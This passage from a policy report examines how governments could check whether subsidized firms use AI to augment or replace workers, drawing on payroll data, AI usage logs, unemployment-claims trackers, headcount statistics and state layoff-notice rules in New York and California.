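A crude classification could be good enough for a condition if firms that scored well on it also kept their workers. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records from January 2021 to July 2025 from ADP, a payroll company that pays about one in six US workers. The paper ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and compared employment across the ranks by age group. Because a company in trouble may cut staff of every kind, it also adjusted for shocks to each firm, so that more exposed jobs were compared with less exposed jobs at the same employer. Since generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most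 exposed occupations had no comparable decline.

The economists then split the occupations by the Anthropic index's labels. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate, but not in those where they mostly used it to augment, which is the strongest support for the labels.

An August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure. Since November 2022, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather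 than decline in the more exposed ones. The adjustment came mainly through less hiring, not more departures, and the update found no widespread job loss across the economy.

The paper describes the pattern without claiming to prove that AI caused it, and it lists several weaknesses. The gap shrinks when the estimates account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. After improvements to the data, the estimates that adjust for a firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. But the pattern remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it kept growing well after interest rates peaked.

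Other studies have found different results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the three economists work, cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that exposure to AI was associated with rising employment across whole sectors in data through 2024. It also cites Tucker, who found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although after adjustment some of these trends may have started before the release. Anthropic's own study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some signs of slower hiring of young workers. These findings are partly compatible, since a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

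Even if the payroll study is right about the cause, its result applies to occupations, while a condition would apply to firms. The study's automation and augmentation labels come from Claude users worldwide, not from the employers in the ADP data, so it can't compare firms that automate with firms that augment. Within an occupation, the relationship could be weaker or reversed. For the June edition of its index, Anthropic linked the logs of about 9,700 users to a survey and found that the people who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be enthusiasts, and their optimism doesn't show what happened to their jobs. Still, an auditor who treated a high automation share as a warning sign would be flagging the workers who feel most secure.

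### A company where AI writes the code

Anthropic's own workforce is a good test of the labels because the company has published so much about it. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a stock-listing filing described in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026). Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

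In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff now spend more of their time on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to track them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, and that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires. Yet Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) notes that the company roughly tripled in size over the past year and that the number of technical jobs grew.

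An inspector could choose any of these facts as the basis for a label:

| Unit | Evidence | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| A code contribution | Claude wrote over 90% | Automation |
| A research project | Claude led about a quarter of the work | Mostly human-led |
| An engineer's day | Directing agents and reviewing their output | Augmentation |
| An entry-level position | Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires | Possible replacement |
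| The company | Headcount roughly tripled | No sign of replacement |

None of these labels is a mistake. The 90% figure is a share, so it does not show whether people do less than they used to. If the same share applied to the volume of code, engineers would write up to 10% of an output 45 times as large, or as much as 4.5 times the entire 2024 amount. They would be writing less than the 2024 total only if Claude's share passed about 98%. This calculation does not show that engineers type more than before, because lines of code are a poor measure of work and Claude's exact share is unknown beyond "more than 90%". But the statistic is consistent with both augmentation and replacement. Some of the extra output is also work nobody would have paid a person to do. In an earlier survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise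 have been done.

The hiring figures have a similar weakness, because a company that tripled its technical hiring while juniors fell from 27% to 9% of recruits would hire as many juniors as before. Managers' reports are better evidence. In an April survey that Wallstreetcn describes, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Usage logs don't record the people managers decided not to hire. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports the same pattern outside the company. People interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

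Anthropic also chose what to publish, and it was preparing to sell shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the workforce study and its framing. A company has reason to tell investors that AI writes nearly all its code. If it were applying for an augmentation subsidy, it could describe the same engineers as far more productive because of AI, without changing any numbers.

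A rule would therefore have to fix the unit in advance. The job is probably the best choice, because it is what most supporters of these subsidies want to protect, but it is also the hardest unit to measure from logs. Logs record prompts, calls and sessions, and even these vary with the product. According to the June edition, the median chat that produces a blog post or article involves 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session for the same purpose contains one human prompt. A firm could raise its augmentation score by making staff use the slower chat product.

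### What an auditor would need

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) observed that only AI providers can see directly what people do with their tools. A government would need access to that information for each subsidized firm, but it is scattered. The insurer might use one vendor's chatbot, another vendor's model inside its claims software and an open-weight model on its own servers, where no outside vendor holds logs. An auditor who saw only the chatbot's logs would see the part of the business where people are most likely to be involved. Some corporate contracts also forbid vendors to keep the content of requests, so a subsidy would have to require firms to store it from the start. The volume of data is less of a problem, since Anthropic has analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people.

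The auditor would then have to connect the logs to jobs. Anthropic concedes in its June edition that it cannot conclusively identify the jobs of the people behind the requests. It infers the task, but a request to check an invoice looks the same whether it comes from an accounting clerk or from the manager who dismissed the clerk. Requests through the API may not name an employee, because a company's software sends them under one shared account. The insurer would have to give the auditor a list matching accounts and software systems to positions, with dates, and keep it current as people changed roles. The auditor could check this list against payroll but could hardly reconstruct it without the firm's help.

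Even if the insurer kept a complete record of AI use from the day it bought the software, the auditor would not know what handlers did before then. Someone would have to record the division of work in advance, perhaps by sampling a few weeks of claims and noting who handled each step.

Access is easier to arrange for a subsidy than for a general regulation, because firms choose whether to apply. The grant agreement could require the firm to consent to an audit and instruct its vendors to cooperate. But the firm's consent does not resolve the privacy and confidentiality concerns of others whose information is in the logs. An insurer's prompts may contain customers' medical details, its pricing methods and material covered by contracts with other companies. Employees also enter private matters. In Anthropic's general sample, around 35% of weekday conversations in chat and Cowork, its product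 for office tasks, are personal. Business accounts may well contain fewer, but if a tax office can read the logs, a supervisor may also ask to see them, and workers who know this will use the tools differently.

To limit exposure, the vendor could keep the transcripts, run an agreed classifier over a firm's logs, and send the government only counts, much as Anthropic publishes shares rather than conversations. The government would then have to trust the classifier and the vendor, which would be reluctant to report that its own customers broke their promises. An independent examiner could check for errors by relabeling a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. Small firms would remain a problem, because a count for three handlers comes close to describing each of them. Anthropic merges occupations with few survey respondents for this reason, but a compliance audit cannot merge an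 applicant with similar firms.

### The human who clicks "approve"

Suppose the insurer has solved all of this and its software now decides 10,000 claims a month with no human involvement. The vendor's log shows 10,000 directive requests, so the automation share is 100%. The firm then adds a step in which a handler opens each proposed decision, asks the software to check it and clicks "approve". If the classifier counts each check as a separate validation conversation, the augmentation share rises to 50%. If it classifies each request and its check together as one task iteration conversation, the share rises to 100%. At 20 seconds per claim, the new step takes about 56 hours a month, or roughly a third of one full-time job.

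The insurer's internal records would look even better, because every claim would carry the name of a human who decided it. This could happen without anyone falsifying anything. A rule requiring a person "in the loop" might even have made this step mandatory.

Real oversight can turn into the same thing without any intent to cheat. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the company's estimates of how long an employee would need just to read a week's output from their agents, at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

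The engineers' review can still be meaningful. People can control work they do not read in full if they run tests, sample the output and look closely at whatever seems risky, as managers do with human staff. Requiring them to read everything would outlaw this sensible supervision, but a rule would be worthless if it counted any click of approval as review.

An auditor could look for signs that handlers actually check the software's decisions. Timestamps would show if a handler approved a 1,000-word file in 20 seconds, when reading it takes about four minutes. The share of decisions that handlers change is less informative, because a low rate could mean either that they weren't checking or that the software was right. A better test is to plant some wrong decisions in the queue, with safeguards so that no customer is harmed, and count how many the handlers catch. The firm would also have to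 show that handlers had the authority and the time to reject a decision.

An insurer could pass all of these tests with very few people. If ten handlers carefully reviewed the claims that 200 used to decide, the logs would record genuine human judgment even though the firm had cut 190 jobs.

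## Reading replacement from employment and payroll records

The insurer's payroll would show the loss of 190 jobs within a few months, however carefully the remaining ten handlers worked. Governments already collect payroll records from almost every employer to administer taxes and unemployment insurance, so a condition based on jobs would need little new reporting. But the payroll would look the same if the insurer had cut those jobs after losing a large customer, because the records include headcount and pay but not why jobs were lost.

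### What governments already hold

US employers file a report every quarter with the state tax they pay to fund unemployment insurance. The report gives a headcount for each month, taken from the pay period that includes the 12th, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *Data Sources and Limitations for QCEW*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says the federal jobs census, which is built mainly on these reports, covers more than 95% of US jobs. Employers also file a wage record for each employee, and a person who loses a job and applies for unemployment benefits creates a third kind of record.

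| Record | How often it arrives | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's tax report | Every quarter | Monthly headcount and total wages in one state |
| Wage record | Every quarter | Each employee's name, Social Security number and total pay |
| Unemployment claim | Whenever someone applies | Last employer, the claimant's own choice of occupation, age, education, place of residence |

Unemployment claims give the fastest signal because the government publishes a national count every week. In September, *Unemployment claims drop to lowest since mid-July, though public anxiety remains* (Vacar, 2026) reported a weekly count of 196,000 new applications. Wage records are slower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Records Program Technical Notes* says that federal statisticians receive a preliminary version about six months after the quarter ends and a final version after about nine.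 State agencies get the records earlier because employers file directly with them.

A subsidy office would also have to get the data from the state or the firm, because federal law lets the Bureau use records only for statistics if it collected them under a pledge of confidentiality. An employee who knowingly discloses such records can go to prison for up to five years. A grant agreement could require the firm to submit copies of its own filings.

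None of these records describes tasks, and a wage record often lacks even a job title. In *The case for enhanced wage records* (2026), Evermore and Raderman report that most states do not ask employers for occupation, hours or work location. The America First Policy Institute's *Modernizing Employment Data Act*, a proposal for fuller records, describes such fields as "unevenly collected in about half of the states". Where states do ask for occupations, some employers enter one code for everybody, so a hospital's nurses and cleaners all appear as doctors. The insurer's eight new fraud investigators could easily go unnoticed in such records. A government could require subsidy recipients to report accurate job titles, but somebody would have to check them. Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too* notes that basic federal funding for the state agencies that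 do this work has fallen by over 30% in two decades, after inflation.

The records also cover only the firm's own employees. Freelancers have no wage record, and agency staff appear in the agency's records. If AI lets the insurer end its contract with an outside call center, the insurer's headcount doesn't change, although people have lost work. If the insurer instead hands some claims to a contractor, its headcount falls although people still do the work. Staff in other countries are missing too, and the tax report covers only one state, usually with no breakdown by worksite, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages*. The records also omit jobs that the firm decided not to fill.

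### The California AI-Unemployment Tracker

California has combined its unemployment claims with research on AI to look for signs of replacement. The dashboard that the state launched in June, the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, counts new claims each month by how exposed the claimant's last occupation was to AI. Claimants choose the occupation from a list when they apply. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, describe two ways of scoring it:

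- Potential exposure is based on whether a language model could cut the time for each of the occupation's tasks by at least half. A task gets half credit if the model would need extra software.
- Observed exposure is based on how often people use Claude for the occupation's tasks, according to the Anthropic Economic Index.

On each measure, "high" exposure means a score in the top quarter. Customer service representatives and software developers are in that group, while truck drivers and nursing assistants have low exposure.

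The first report found no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. High-exposure occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. But among high-exposure workers with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers also rose in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. However, technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic, and the researchers do not attribute the increases to AI alone.

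The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows a small decline in high-exposure claims in its latest update, which has data for October 2026. These claims averaged about 49,800 a month over the previous three months on the potential measure, down 1.3%, and about 64,500 on the observed measure, down 2.0%. Both changes are seasonally adjusted and within the normal range. Seasonal adjustment can reverse the direction of a change, as in the September update, which reported a modest rise in adjusted claims although the unadjusted average on the potential measure had fallen by 4.4%.

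Hyman and colleagues tested whether benefit claims pick up AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs. Claims from these employers' staff had been around 100 a week and jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among people in exposed occupations. Roughly 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect a sudden mass layoff, but it misses a large minority of the people affected, even when the researchers already know which employers to check.

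A flat statewide line is also weaker evidence against replacement than it seems. US workers spent only 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, according to Meng and Chen (2026) in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*. They test whether national employment surveys can exclude the extreme case in which employers turned all of that saved time into job cuts. In their main comparison, the surveys cannot exclude it, because that case corresponds to an employment response of 0.36 per unit of AI time and the data are consistent with responses of up to 0.39. The calculation assumes that workers' AI time is proportional to their occupation's exposure, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. Still, people use AI for so little of their work that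 employers could have turned all the saved time into job cuts without a clear effect on total employment.

### Why exposure does not identify an employer

Everyone in an occupation gets the same exposure score, so a claims handler at an insurer that has never bought AI scores the same as one whose employer has automated the whole department. Hyman and colleagues say they cannot determine from their measures why an employer laid workers off, and that they would need to know which firms had adopted AI to attribute the claims to it.

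The scores are coarse even as descriptions of occupations, because California's claims use broader job categories than the exposure research does. In an example from the technical appendix by Hyman and colleagues, the category for computing and account-recording work includes bookkeepers, who score 0.80 on potential exposure, and stock clerks, who score 0.18. The category's average, weighted by employment, is 0.53, which is above the cutoff of 0.49, so a stock clerk who chooses it counts as highly exposed.

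The insurer's 20 missing handlers would not register at all. They retired or changed teams, so nobody had a reason to claim unemployment benefits.

Surveys can get closer by asking who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly government records. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers took on new tasks, but average earnings and hours had not changed two years after ChatGPT's release. The estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. This is much better evidence than exposure scores, but because it measures averages, it could miss a workplace that cut a tenth of its staff if another of the same size added a tenth.

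### Average effects and single firms

Economists can estimate the counterfactual for groups of firms when something unrelated to their hiring plans causes some to adopt AI before others.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found such a case in GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They studied 5,414 firms that already used GitHub's software for managing code and had set regular contract review dates before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. Firms with earlier reviews had an earlier convenient time to buy Copilot, whatever their hiring plans. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. If Copilot explains the whole difference, it cut quarterly technical hiring by about 29% at the firms that adopted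 it because of the review. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

The study also shows that simpler comparisons can mislead. Relative to firms that never bought Copilot, technical hiring at firms that did fell 10.1% after late 2022, while their technical headcount rose 6.7%. Both differences arose because the adopters had hired unusually heavily in 2021, which left them with larger workforces and made their later hiring look weak. An official who didn't know this would conclude from the hiring figure that AI had destroyed jobs, or from the headcount figure that it had created them.

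Other studies of adopting firms have conflicting results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment declined relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because hiring slowed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study by Baird and colleagues that associates Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

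Even if economists settled AI's average effect on employment, a subsidy office would have to judge each firm separately. Ordinary changes in headcount mostly cancel out across a large group of firms. Suppose a typical firm's headcount varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10%, so about two-thirds of firms end the year within 10% of where they started. The difference between the averages of two groups of 1,000 such firms would have a standard error of 10 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.45 percentage points. If AI replaced 5% of jobs in one group, the effect would be easy to detect. At a single firm, a 5% loss would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation because it is only half the standard deviation.

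### How often a headcount rule would be wrong

The numbers in this example are invented. As before, headcount varies with a standard deviation of 10%, and without AI it is as likely to rise as to fall. Some firms use AI to replace 5% of their jobs, so their expected change in headcount is −5% instead of zero. The government recovers its money from any firm whose headcount falls by more than 5% in a year.

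If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance of a penalty depends on how far the 5% limit is from the firm's expected change, measured in standard deviations. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

- A firm that replaced no one loses the money with probability Φ((−5 − 0)/10) = Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.
- A firm that replaced 5% of its jobs loses it with probability Φ((−5 + 5)/10) = Φ(0), or 50%.

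The rule therefore misses half the firms it is meant to catch, because they happened to be growing for other reasons. It also penalizes almost a third of the firms that kept their promise but had a bad year. Moving the limit exchanges one error for the other:

| Money recovered if headcount falls by more than | Replacing firms caught | Other firms penalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 31% |
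| 10% | 31% | 16% |
| 15% | 16% | 7% |

The share of penalties that are deserved also depends on how common replacement is. If 200 of 1,000 subsidized firms replace workers, the 5% rule penalizes 100 of them and about 247 of the other 800, so only 29% of the penalized firms have replaced workers. If half of the 1,000 replace workers, the share rises to 62%.

Checking more often makes honest firms more likely to be penalized. If the condition runs for three years, like the insurer's, and the office compares each year with the one before, a firm that never replaces anyone has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.69³) of being penalized at least once. This assumes that good and bad years are independent.

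For the rule to catch 90% of replacing firms and penalize only 5% of the others, AI's effect on headcount would have to be about 2.9 times the standard deviation of normal headcount changes. A 5% effect would be large enough only if that standard deviation were about 1.7% or less. If normal variation stayed the same, AI would have to replace about 29% of the jobs. A headcount test could therefore work for drastic cuts at a stable employer, such as an insurer that goes from 200 handlers to ten. It is least useful for small firms, where one resignation among ten employees is a 10% drop.

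An office could investigate firms whose headcount falls instead of penalizing them. This would spare honest firms an automatic penalty, but investigators would need other evidence of why headcount fell, and the rule would still miss half of the firms that replace workers with AI.

### Choosing a baseline

The illustration compares each firm with its own past. A baseline that better predicted what the firm would have done without AI would leave less unexplained variation. If industry trends accounted for half the variance in headcount, removing them would reduce the standard deviation from 10% to about 7.1%, and the 5% rule would penalize 24% of honest firms instead of 31%. If comparison with closely matched firms removed three-quarters of the variance, the rule would penalize 16%. It would still catch only half of the replacing firms, but the office could then set a stricter limit to catch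 more of them without penalizing more than the original 31% of honest firms.

| Baseline | Error it reduces | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's past headcount | Differences in size between firms | Treats any change in business as a change in AI use |
| Industry trend | Shocks that hit every firm in the industry | Hides replacement that the whole industry is carrying out |
| Matched firms | Differences in growth, size and type of business | Depends on finding enough similar firms that don't use AI |
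| The firm's past wage bill | Cuts in hours or pay that leave headcount unchanged | Mixes job losses with raises, bonuses and severance |

Past headcount is a very practical target because the insurer knows on the day of purchase that its target is 200. But headcount on that date can be unrepresentative even if nobody chose the date for that reason. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that adopted early had just had a hiring boom. Such firms may shrink back toward their usual size whether or not AI replaces anyone. The target is too easy for a firm growing by 20% a year, which could replace a tenth of its staff and still pass.

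Comparing the insurer with an industry trend would account for its mild winter, provided other insurers had the same weather. The comparison fails when AI spreads quickly. If every insurer replaces 5% of its handlers, the industry average also falls by 5%, and a replacing firm looks the same as an honest firm does in normal times. In the illustration, the share of replacing firms caught would drop from 50% to 31%. An insurer that kept all its handlers would appear to be expanding.

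Matched firms that have not adopted AI can provide a closer approximation to a true counterfactual, but they are becoming scarce. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms in the Copilot study had adopted it, and the rest were smaller and less technical. A subsidy office also can't rely on chance timing, as the contract reviews did, because firms choose when to apply. If a program had more applicants than it could fund, it could choose recipients by lottery and use the other applicants as a fair comparison group. This would give a reliable estimate of the subsidy's average effect, but it would not show which recipients had replaced workers.

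Matching also makes the target unpredictable. The insurer would learn how many handlers it should have kept only after the government had processed its competitors' records, and it could not check the calculation because those records are confidential. Commercial data would avoid the secrecy and could include staff abroad, but they have their own errors. Raymond and Dillon used figures from Revelio Labs, which relies mainly on LinkedIn profiles. For listed companies, the figures had a correlation of 0.76 with reported headcount but only 0.58 with annual changes in headcount, the measure a condition would test.

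A wage-bill baseline needs an adjustment for ordinary raises. If pay rises by 3% a year, a firm can cut its headcount by about 8% over three years without reducing its wage bill. Most states also count severance as wages, so a mass layoff can raise the wage bill in the quarter it happens.

The best baseline for a single firm is probably its past headcount adjusted for the industry trend, with a wide margin before any penalty. Publishing the formula in advance would at least let firms track where they stand during the year. The rule would be meant to catch large cuts, and the government would have to accept that it would usually miss a firm replacing 5% of its workers.

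### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Much of the early adjustment to AI happens in recruitment. In the Copilot study, the number of people leaving technical jobs did not detectably change in the year after a contract review, but technical job postings fell by about 14%. Postings stayed open as long as before, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people and had no more trouble finding them. At firms that adopted Copilot because of the reviews, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady.

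Unemployment claims almost completely miss reduced hiring, because people can't claim for a job they never got. Young people are also less likely to qualify for benefits because they haven't worked long enough. Hyman and colleagues give this as one reason why the California tracker shows no special rise in claims among young people, while payroll studies such as ADP's find that fewer young people work in jobs exposed to AI.

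A hiring slowdown shows up late in headcount. The average firm in the Copilot sample had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% drop in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical staff. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the gap in headcount would take about two years to become statistically detectable, even when averaged over thousands of firms. A 2% gap would be undetectable at a single firm whose headcount varies by 10%.

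A full hiring freeze reduces staff much faster. The same average firm hires about 212 technical workers a year, roughly a quarter of its technical staff. If about as many people leave, it could shrink that staff by 5% in around ten weeks without dismissing anyone. A rule against layoffs would not cover this, and the firm might have started the freeze without having decided to replace people.

Slow attrition is even harder to detect. A firm that uses AI to shrink its staff by 2% a year will have lost almost 10% after five years, but in any single year it has a 38% chance of breaking the 5% limit, compared with 31% for a firm that replaces no one. Comparing the fifth year with the first would capture the accumulated loss, but also five years of other changes in the business.

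Wage records can at least reveal hiring, because a new Social Security number on the payroll usually means a new employee. A condition could require the firm to refill, say, 80% of the positions that employees leave. That rule would have caught the insurer, which refilled none of its twelve vacated positions. But firms also stop hiring when business is slow. Among firms in the Copilot sample that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. A refill rule would have penalized many of them for a downturn in the technology industry.

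The records are much better suited to checking the narrower promise suggested earlier, that everyone employed on the day of purchase keeps their pay for three years. An official could take the 200 names from that quarter's records and look for them in each later quarter. The insurer's eight fraud investigators would still be listed, with their current pay. The twelve retirees would be missing, and the official would have to confirm that they left by choice.

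## Asking employers to declare that AI replaced workers

Payroll records show that a job has gone but not why. The simplest way to find out is to ask the employer, and some US states now do this when a company plans a mass layoff. Larger employers must already send workers and officials a WARN notice (named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act), and these states have added questions about AI to the notice. No subsidy depends on the answers, so they show how candid employers are when little money is at stake.

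### New York's checkbox

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers whether AI contributed to layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The form has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick it must name the technology (National Law Review, *New York WARN Act*, 2026).

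No employer in New York ticked the box in the first year. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports a total of more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, repeated the finding in December that no employer had ticked the box. The published counts cover little more than the first year, so an employer may have ticked it since.

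If all the employers answered accurately, AI rarely contributed to mass layoffs in New York. With no cases among 162 employers, the true share would probably be below 2%, treating them as a random sample. The alternative is that AI contributed more often and employers did not report it, and there are several reasons to suspect this:

- New York added the question to the form without amending the statute. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory, but National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether it is optional.
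- Employers have no guidance on what counts as automation, or on whether AI has to be the only cause.
- A blank box can mean "no", or that the employer skipped the question. Either way, the employer has not made a statement that anyone could later prove false.
- Ticking the box brings the employer no benefit and may bring bad publicity. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified this reluctance as an obstacle before the question took effect.

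Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney whom Giella interviewed, thinks that without clearer rules "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

The notices also miss many job losses. New York generally requires a notice when an employer lays off at least 25 full-time workers who make up a third of a site's staff, or at least 250 regardless of their share. A bank with 1,000 people in one building could therefore lay off 200 of them without filing one. The insurer's twelve retirements and eight transfers would not require a notice either.

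### What employers announce

Employers mention AI far more often in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US-based employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put November's total at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November, or 21% of all cuts in that period, according to Giella. They had cited it for 54,694 over the same months of 2025. The firm's Andy Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI.

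Comparing 142,393 with New York's zero exaggerates the conflict, because most of the New York notices date from 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, cites Challenger's figure of 54,836 cuts attributed to AI that year. New York has about 6% of US jobs, so its proportional share of those cuts would be around 3,300, or nearly 12% of the workers covered by its notices. Zero is still surprisingly low, though less so if most of the companies that cited AI were in other states.

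Differences in coverage explain some of the remaining gap. Challenger counts announced plans, while a WARN notice covers a particular layoff at a particular site. A company that announces 1,000 cuts may spread them over two years, make some by leaving vacancies unfilled, or change its mind. Challenger's count can also miss replacement, because a company that quietly stops hiring has nothing to announce.

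The two sources may also define an AI layoff differently. The California analysis describes three large companies that linked job cuts to AI this year. Jack Dorsey, founder of the payments company Block, attributed a 40% cut to AI tools combined with "smaller and flatter teams". Oracle laid off about 30,000 people to help pay for AI infrastructure. Meta reportedly planned cuts both to offset its infrastructure spending and because it expected AI to make its staff more efficient. Only Block's explanation is mainly about AI doing or speeding up the work. Oracle could truthfully say both that AI was the reason for its layoffs and that no AI system had taken over those jobs.

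Companies also have reasons to tell investors and regulators different things. A chief executive who blames AI for layoffs sounds more capable than one who blames weak sales or earlier overhiring. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, which the California analysis cites, 59% said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". They may have been emphasizing a real cause rather than inventing one, and a poll by an employment website is not strong evidence. But Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also questioned in October whether labor data supported employers' explanations.

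Challenger's count therefore can't be used to check the accuracy of New York's notices. Employers probably overstate AI's role in some announcements and understate it on the state's form, and neither source shows by how much.

### How California's SB 951 changed

California wrote its question for employers into a statute, SB 951, after struggling to describe the link between AI and a layoff. The law firms Fisher Phillips, in *California bills would require human review of AI firings*, and Ogletree Deakins described the early drafts. A June analysis by the California Legislature and an attorney's commentary published by Thomson Reuters (2026) cover the middle drafts, and CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

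| Version | Required link to AI | Layoffs covered | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced | "due to the use of" AI | Mass layoffs | 90 days |
| Early draft | "in whole or primarily" | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 90 days |
| Early June 2026 | "in whole" | Layoffs within any 12 months | 60 days |
| 22 June 2026 | "in whole" | 50 or more workers within 30 days | 60 days |
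| Enacted 30 September 2026 | "in whole or in substantial part" | Those already covered by California's WARN law | 60 days |

The "in whole" wording would have made the law almost useless. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, argued that a layoff caused entirely by AI was "nearly impossible to establish" because companies cut jobs for several reasons at once. It said that employers in New York had attributed none of more than 160 notices solely to AI. The Assembly committee accepted that layoffs have several causes, but it widened the test instead of abandoning it.

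The association's account of New York was inaccurate. The 160 were employers, not notices, and the form asked whether technology had contributed, not whether it was the sole cause. That question is, if anything, broader than California's final wording. New York's employers still reported no cases, so a broad definition alone may not produce more candid answers in California.

The final law does at least ask for more than a tick. If AI or other automation caused a layoff in whole or in substantial part, the notice must contain:

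- the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top;
- the number of layoffs substantially due to automation, with the occupations and work locations;
- the job functions that the technology will take over; and
- the type of AI system or other technology involved.

An investigator could check these details. If the insurer wrote that software now assessed routine water damage claims, a former handler could say whether that was true. Human Resources Director reports that Challenger and the labor data company Lightcast also think employers who blame AI should name the work it changes.

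California's employment department must publish summaries of the notices and quarterly statewide figures. The law takes effect in July 2027, according to Giella. In May, the department warned that it might not be able to meet the original date of January 2027 because of the computer changes. It estimated that the version of the bill with the January date would cost $1.8 million initially and at least $400,000 a year afterwards, according to a fiscal analysis by the California Legislature.

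The enacted law omits several provisions from earlier drafts, which counted independent contractors, gave displaced workers at larger employers the first chance to bid for other jobs there, and required the notice to name the company that supplied the AI. Another provision would have required employers to report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The enacted law replaces this duty with a state study of AI and hiring, due by January 2028. The reporting duty would probably not have covered the insurer's twelve unfilled jobs unless the insurer had permanently stopped hiring claims handlers.

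### What each wording asks an employer to establish

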